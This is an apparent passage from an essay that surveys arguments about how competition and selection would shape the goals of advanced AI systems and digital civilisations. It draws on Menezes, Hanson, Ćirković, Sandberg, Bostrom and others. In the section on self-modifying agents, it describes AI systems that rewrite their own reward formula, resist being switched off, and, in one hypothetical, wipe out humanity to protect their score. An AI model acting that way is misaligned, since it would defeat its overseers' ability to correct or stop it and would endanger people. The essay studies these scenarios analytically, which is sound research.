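*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, argues that competition between advanced AI systems would eventually favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligence could still have strange goals and need not care about people, but an agent that can reflect on and improve itself would probably not keep a petty goal, such as making paperclips, in a competitive world.

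The argument is that a petty goal, such as making paperclips, puts an agent at a disadvantage. The agent has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive, while its rivals can accept them. Intelligence, by contrast, is useful in every environment. Humans may be an example of goals growing with intelligence, since an urge to explore the next valley has become a project to map the early universe.

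The burden could be tiny, though. A paperclip-maximiser could spend centuries improving its mind and gathering resources before making any paperclips, and until then it would behave much like a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake. The essay concedes that an agent can pursue knowledge and resources without valuing them in themselves, but argues that selection also depends on whether the agent's motives survive reflection and unexpected changes.

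Selection would also need time and competitors. The essay acknowledges that an agent with a petty goal, such as making paperclips, might win control early and suppress all its rivals, but argues that staying in control would require constant thought, since the agent would have to watch for threats and police its own descendants. That is a good reason for the agent to remain intelligent, but it could do so in order to keep making paperclips.

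One reader objected that ants are very successful without being very intelligent. If small programs could copy themselves using few resources and take useful features from each other, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few highly intelligent ones. For example, a simple agent that doubles every hour could have nearly 17 million descendants after a day, while a clever one that doubles once a day would have two. The reply was that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

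That reply shows that intelligence can bring power, but not that selection always favours intelligence. Humans dominate many environments and still share them with vast numbers of ants and bacteria. A digital world might likewise contain a few very intelligent agents and countless simple ones. The essay says that if agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lost to agents with narrow goals in complex environments, that would be evidence against its view.

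If the essay is right, it supports step 4 of the argument, that superintelligent agents will want resources without limit. An agent that always wants to become more intelligent would always have a use for more computing power, even if its original goal was satiable.

### Agents that rewrite their own goals

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about AI systems that people design. He assumes that such a system tries to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome. He argues that a superintelligence would eventually find a way to change the formula, give itself an infinite score and stop doing anything. Systems that evolve would be different, because selection would keep only those that act to preserve themselves or their kind.

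His example is a puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a grid of nine spaces. An AI loses one point for each step it takes and gets 100 points if the tiles are in order. If the shortest solution takes two steps, the AI can score at most 98 by solving the puzzle. But if it can replace the scoring formula with one that always gives infinity, it can beat 98 without putting the tiles in order.

This conclusion depends on which formula the AI uses to judge the change. Suppose it spends one step rewriting the formula and then stops. This plan scores infinity under the new formula but −1 under the old one, because the tiles are still out of order. An AI that chooses its actions by the old formula will prefer to solve the puzzle. For a similar reason, Gallow's Sia usually kept her desires.

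Menezes's argument works better for a terminal reward-seeker, an AI that wants a high score for its own sake. Even this AI might stay active to prevent anyone from switching it off or resetting its score. A reader of *Physics of RL* described an extreme case, in which an AI sets its reward to infinity only after wiping out humanity and building an impenetrable fortress around its processors. How far it would go depends on whether it cares about keeping its high score or only about having it now.

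Menezes also argues that protecting the formula makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous. The longer the superintelligence takes to break the protection, the more likely it is to start an evolutionary process first, and the products of that process would seek to persist. Commercial selection could have a similar effect. A company whose AI stopped working would replace it with one that kept going, so more and more of the systems in use would be ones that don't rewrite their goals in this way.

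## Competition over the very long run

Selection among today's AI systems depends largely on what companies and their customers choose. Over thousands or millions of years that could change, because digital minds might copy themselves without permission, and people or machines might settle planets too far away to control from Earth. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish agents in such conditions. Other writers have asked whether it would favour expansion, speed or patience, each of which would create a different demand for resources.

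### Empires and city-states

In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Ćirković (2008) disputes the common expectation that advanced civilisations will fill the galaxy as living things have filled almost every habitable place on Earth. He argues that the tendency to fill every niche is a product of natural selection and isn't built into life or intelligence. Digital minds would have no genes to pass on and no infants to protect, and could copy themselves whenever they liked, so he thinks most of the motives that drove their ancestors to expand would disappear.

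Ćirković compares two simplified kinds of civilisation. An "empire-state" spreads from star to star and keeps using more resources. A "city-state" stays close to its home star and concentrates on using what it has more efficiently, especially for computing. One reason to stay compact is that computers 100 light-years apart need 200 years to exchange a question and an answer. Another is that the home star can supply plenty of energy. Fusion converts less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of a dead star can provide at least ten times as much.

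Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, makes a related argument from diminishing returns. Suppose a civilisation wants to preserve its knowledge, and each colony has an independent 50% chance of doing so. With ten colonies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, and an eleventh adds only about 0.05 percentage points. A civilisation with a goal like this would have little reason to settle a whole galaxy.

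Even if most civilisations reason this way, a few exceptions, or perhaps just one, could fill space. If there are 1,000 civilisations and each has a 1% chance of becoming an expander, the chance that at least one does is 99.996%. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) restate an earlier result that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could use one solar system's resources to send colonising machines to nearly every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe.

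An expander could also arise inside a city-state. If some digital minds copy themselves more often than others, and their copies inherit the habit, Lewontin's three conditions hold and the habit spreads. Digital minds might well lose the biological urge to reproduce, as Ćirković expects, but selection could then give them a new one. They might also want distant resources as a means to another goal.

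Ćirković mentions that efficient city-states might contain any empire-builders nearby. That would answer the objection if the city-states could detect nearly every expander early and stop it, but they would need to project power far beyond their own star systems. He also counts the fact that astronomers have seen no galactic empires as weak support for his view, but they would also see none if technological civilisations were extremely rare.

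### The race at the frontier

If several groups do expand, they may have to race each other. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists moving through space. They travel in "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, build up a colony, and launch more seeds. The model makes several assumptions:

- Colonists differ in what they value, pass their values on, and act independently of distant colonies.
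- Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it.
- Technology has stopped improving.
- The race has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

The colonists at the front are then the ones whose lineage has the highest average speed. If a colony spends s years at an oasis and its seeds fly x light-years at speed v, then, ignoring the time a seed needs to stop:

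average speed = x / (s + x/v)

A colony that stays longer can launch more seeds, so it can aim at a more distant oasis and still expect one to survive. But staying also takes time. In an invented example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still working fail every 10 light-years.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance at which one seed survives on average | Years in flight | Average speed (light-years per year) |
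|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 40 light-years | 80 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 100 light-years | 200 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 16,384 | 140 light-years | 280 | 0.24 |

Colonists who stay for 100 years move fastest, because growth at the oasis slows after that. At the very front, only one seed from each oasis survives on average. If two regularly survived, the colonists could aim farther away and move faster.

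Selection would also favour putting a lot of resources into making seeds tougher. If a tougher design made half of the seeds fail every 20 light-years instead of every 10, a colony would need to send only 32 seeds, rather than 1,024, for an average of one to reach an oasis 100 light-years away. It would therefore be worth using up to 32 times as many resources on each seed.

Any luxury slows a lineage down, though sometimes only a little. A colony that spends half its resources on sculpture can launch 512 seeds after 100 years. These seeds can travel 90 light-years, so the lineage advances at an average of 0.32 light-years per year. That is less than 4% slower than the front, but after 100,000 years the sculptors are about 1,200 light-years behind it, and others have already taken the best oases.

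Hanson compares the colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. They use up whatever supports rapid growth, however wastefully, because someone else would take anything they saved, as with yeast in a shared flask. They ignore resources that take too long to exploit, which might include most starlight. Selection at such a frontier would therefore favour agents who strongly want resources they can exploit quickly and have little interest in slower ones, rather than agents who want as much as possible of everything.

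Slower colonists might come later and use what the first wave left. Hanson says his model doesn't deal with them properly, but notes that a second wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49. In a later, less technical chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. The model is best read as an account of what happens if nobody controls the race, which he doesn't claim is the most likely future.

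### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues describe a future in which patience is an advantage. They suggest that advanced civilisations might expand, secure enough matter, and then sleep until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. Such sleep would help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large and old universe.

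The reason to wait comes from the physics of computing. Erasing one bit of memory in surroundings at temperature T requires at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Some computers could in principle avoid erasing most of their data, but they would still have to erase errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 kelvins, or 3 degrees above absolute zero, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²² bits. In about 1.4 trillion years, space will reach its lowest temperature, and one joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

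A civilisation that can pause itself wouldn't experience the wait, but it would have to keep its members from using the saved resources early and defend its territory against others. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it could do both, and that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. Their sleeping civilisations therefore want far more than Ćirković's city-states do, although he is one of those colleagues.

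The gain from waiting probably isn't real under present conditions. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, explain that erasing a bit means moving disorder, or entropy, out of the computer's memory. The aestivation argument assumes that this entropy has to go into the background radiation. But it can go into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, and the universe is full of such things. If a system has entropy S and could hold at most S_max with the same energy, it can absorb:

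number of bits = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

Suppose a civilisation has two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvins and one at 100, and each takes one joule to warm by one degree. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and push the entropy into the colder block, until both are at 250 kelvins. In the ideal case, this erases about 4.7 × 10²² bits. That number does not depend on the temperature of space, so the civilisation could not erase more bits by waiting for space to cool.

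Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting for space to cool is worthwhile only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference it can exploit, such as differences in temperature. Until then, the cooling is an extra reason to acquire more resources. For example, a civilisation could trap some of today's radiation in an insulated container and later exploit the difference in temperature between that radiation and another store. Even cold, inert matter would be useful as building material. Their model is simplified, and they warn that more realistic cosmology might weaken the case for waiting even after a civilisation has exhausted these opportunities.

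The criticism removes the main reason to sleep now, but a patient civilisation could still want to stop stars from radiating their energy into empty space. Patience therefore doesn't imply modest demands, since a civilisation that appeared to be doing very little might be saving every resource within reach.

### What competition might remove

Competition could also change what minds are like. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines digital copies of human minds that hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decisions about their own lives. Those that keep doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out, until perhaps no conscious being is left. In his other scenario, minds stay conscious, but the ones that spend time on friendship, music or jokes lose to those that do only dull work. Bostrom doesn't predict either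 outcome, but he argues that past progress gives us little reason to be confident that evolution will avoid them.

People danced and joked in the Stone Age too, when life was hard. Bostrom suggests that such behaviour may have survived because it was a wasteful but credible display of health, wit or status, as in the handicap principle. But digital minds might reproduce without attracting partners. They might also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities, just as a borrower today can show a bank her accounts instead of wearing a Rolex. And the displays that survive may not be ones we would value. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

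A type of agent can survive and grow richer while its share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends some of its income on music and grows by 2%. After 400 years, the music lovers are about 2,750 times as rich as they were at the start, but their share of total wealth has fallen from half to 2%. Bostrom would still regard this as a disaster, because the other group would control nearly all the resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. He also doubts that the music lovers could protect their property indefinitely.

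Growth like this can't continue forever, and digital populations could reach their limits quickly. A digital mind might copy itself within days, but territory grows much more slowly. Even colonists spreading at the speed of light would need 260 years to double the volume of a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years, and 260,000 years if the radius were a million light-years. Bostrom expects average income to fall until minds can barely afford to reproduce, unless something restrains copying.

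The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, expects reproductive competition to return even among superintelligences. A system that can copy itself and give its descendants a stable design can start a lineage that grows exponentially. Other minds then have to compete with that lineage for space and energy, even if they have no interest in reproducing. A future without such competition is unstable because a single lineage can end it. The same point counts against Ćirković's city-states.

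Schwitzgebel is more hopeful than Bostrom about which traits would win. Evolution often rewards cooperation, and sexual selection might favour superintelligences with great artistic taste or benevolence. Sexual selection would require digital minds to have something like mates. They might, for example, choose whose traits to combine with their own when they design a successor. If they only copied themselves, taste and benevolence would have to bring some other advantage, such as better allies.

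### Copying the fastest strategy

The music lovers lost ground because they spent their money while the other group reinvested. If they had also reinvested everything for 400 years, both groups would have become about 136,000 times richer, and the music lovers would still have owned half of the total, which they could then have spent on music. Assadi credits this argument to Carl Shulman and says that Paul Christiano elaborated it. An agent with patient, long-term values can copy whatever strategy grows fastest and act on its values later, so competition doesn't have to remove those values.

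In space, the difference between the two kinds of colonist could be tiny. A seed must already carry a lot of information about navigation and manufacturing, and instructions to build concert halls one day would add very little. If they slowed a lineage by one part in a billion, it would be only 10 light-years behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. An endless race would magnify even that difference, but the race has to end because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

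Hanson gives some support to this argument in his 2008 chapter. He assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than it would take to conquer it. Colonists who fall behind can then give up the race and keep what they have. Selection works only weakly against lineages that leave a few such settlers behind, because the settlers need very few resources to start with. Life far behind the frontier would therefore depend largely on what the settlers happened to value.

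The argument has demanding conditions:

- The agents must care enough about the distant future to wait.
- They must be able to work out the fastest strategy and follow it.
- Their values must survive many rounds of copying and learning.
- They must eventually reach a point where rivals can't take what they have.

Copying a rival's strategy works badly for values that concern the present. Someone who wants to enjoy life now, or who refuses to lie or seize other people's land, can't copy a strategy that requires the opposite without giving up what she values. And if the danger from rivals never ends, an agent that waits for safety before spending its resources will never spend them. Bostrom notes that some agents might survive only by suppressing their love of worthwhile activities forever.

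Values might also change during the wait. Bostrom thinks advanced civilisations could make random copying errors negligible, but learning, new abilities and new combinations of mental modules could still change what minds want. If each generation of a lineage has a 0.1% chance of losing its original values, and lost values never return, about 37% of lineages would still have them after 1,000 generations and about 0.005% after 10,000.

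Even if the values survive, the race may consume much of what the agents hoped to use. Patient agents who love music would build fast, tough seeds just as wastefully as everyone else, like trees that all grow tall to compete for light. They would have less reason to do so once few unclaimed stars were left, but they couldn't recover the resources they had already burned.

The argument is more persuasive about final goals than about behaviour. Patient agents who wanted music, knowledge or paperclips could all keep their goals, but they would all first gather resources as fast as they could. An agent with a satiable goal would have less reason to do so. It might keep the little it needed if it could defend it, while its share of the universe shrank towards zero. Agents with open-ended goals could therefore end up with most resources, even if most agents at the start were easily satisfied.

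### How a single power could end selection

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He describes three things that could prevent it. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Independent groups could agree to restrain themselves, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s when they divided the sea into numbered spots and took turns using them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their rivals. For example, hunter-gatherers on some remote islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't yet reach them.

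If competition would certainly prevail without any of these, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Probabilities of 60%, 70% and 50%, for example, give a result of 21%. These figures are illustrative, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. To be confident that humanity will choose its future, a person has to be confident that at least one of the three safeguards will appear.

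Bostrom argues that if competition leads to one of his bad outcomes by default, only a "singleton" could reliably prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance. It could stop selection by interfering with any of the conditions that selection needs. For example, it could check every copy of a digital mind to prevent unwanted variation, or use taxes and subsidies to change which types are fittest.

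The sippers and gulpers show how a tax could work. Gulping brings one extra offspring, so if a ruler imposes a fine on it worth 1.5 offspring, sippers do better by half an offspring and take over. The average then rises from 2 offspring to 3, so even a local ruler might gain from this policy when competing with other groups. But a local ruler who subsidises music in ways that slow growth falls behind neighbours who don't. Bostrom therefore thinks that protecting unproductive activities requires a power with no outside competitors.

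Such a power would have to act before colonists were out of reach. Hanson argues that while the region near Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overtake any colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows, those who leave at high speed can no longer be caught. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay colonisation until it knew how to build colonists who wanted to obey its basic laws and would make sure that their descendants did too.

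Advanced AI could make this kind of control last. Assadi points out that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems that enforced a society's rules wouldn't have to age, and their operators could restore an earlier version if the systems' goals began to drift. But control would have to last an extremely long time. A world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time Earth can support life. Competition could also resume whenever its territory met another civilisation's.

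Ending selection wouldn't necessarily limit the demand for resources. A singleton could decide to leave most of the galaxy alone, since it would have no rivals to outgrow. But if it wanted as much music or knowledge as possible, it would still have a use for every star it could reach. The main difference is that it could use them slowly and efficiently, without rushing to beat rivals.

Bostrom and Assadi warn that a single power could become a permanent tyranny. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to compare itself with, and could stagnate without falling behind anyone. It might also decay, because no competitor would punish its mistakes. Assadi thinks voluntary coordination may be a more promising way to restrain competition, but it requires agents to make promises that others can trust. Future technology might help them prove that they will keep their word, or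 lie more convincingly.
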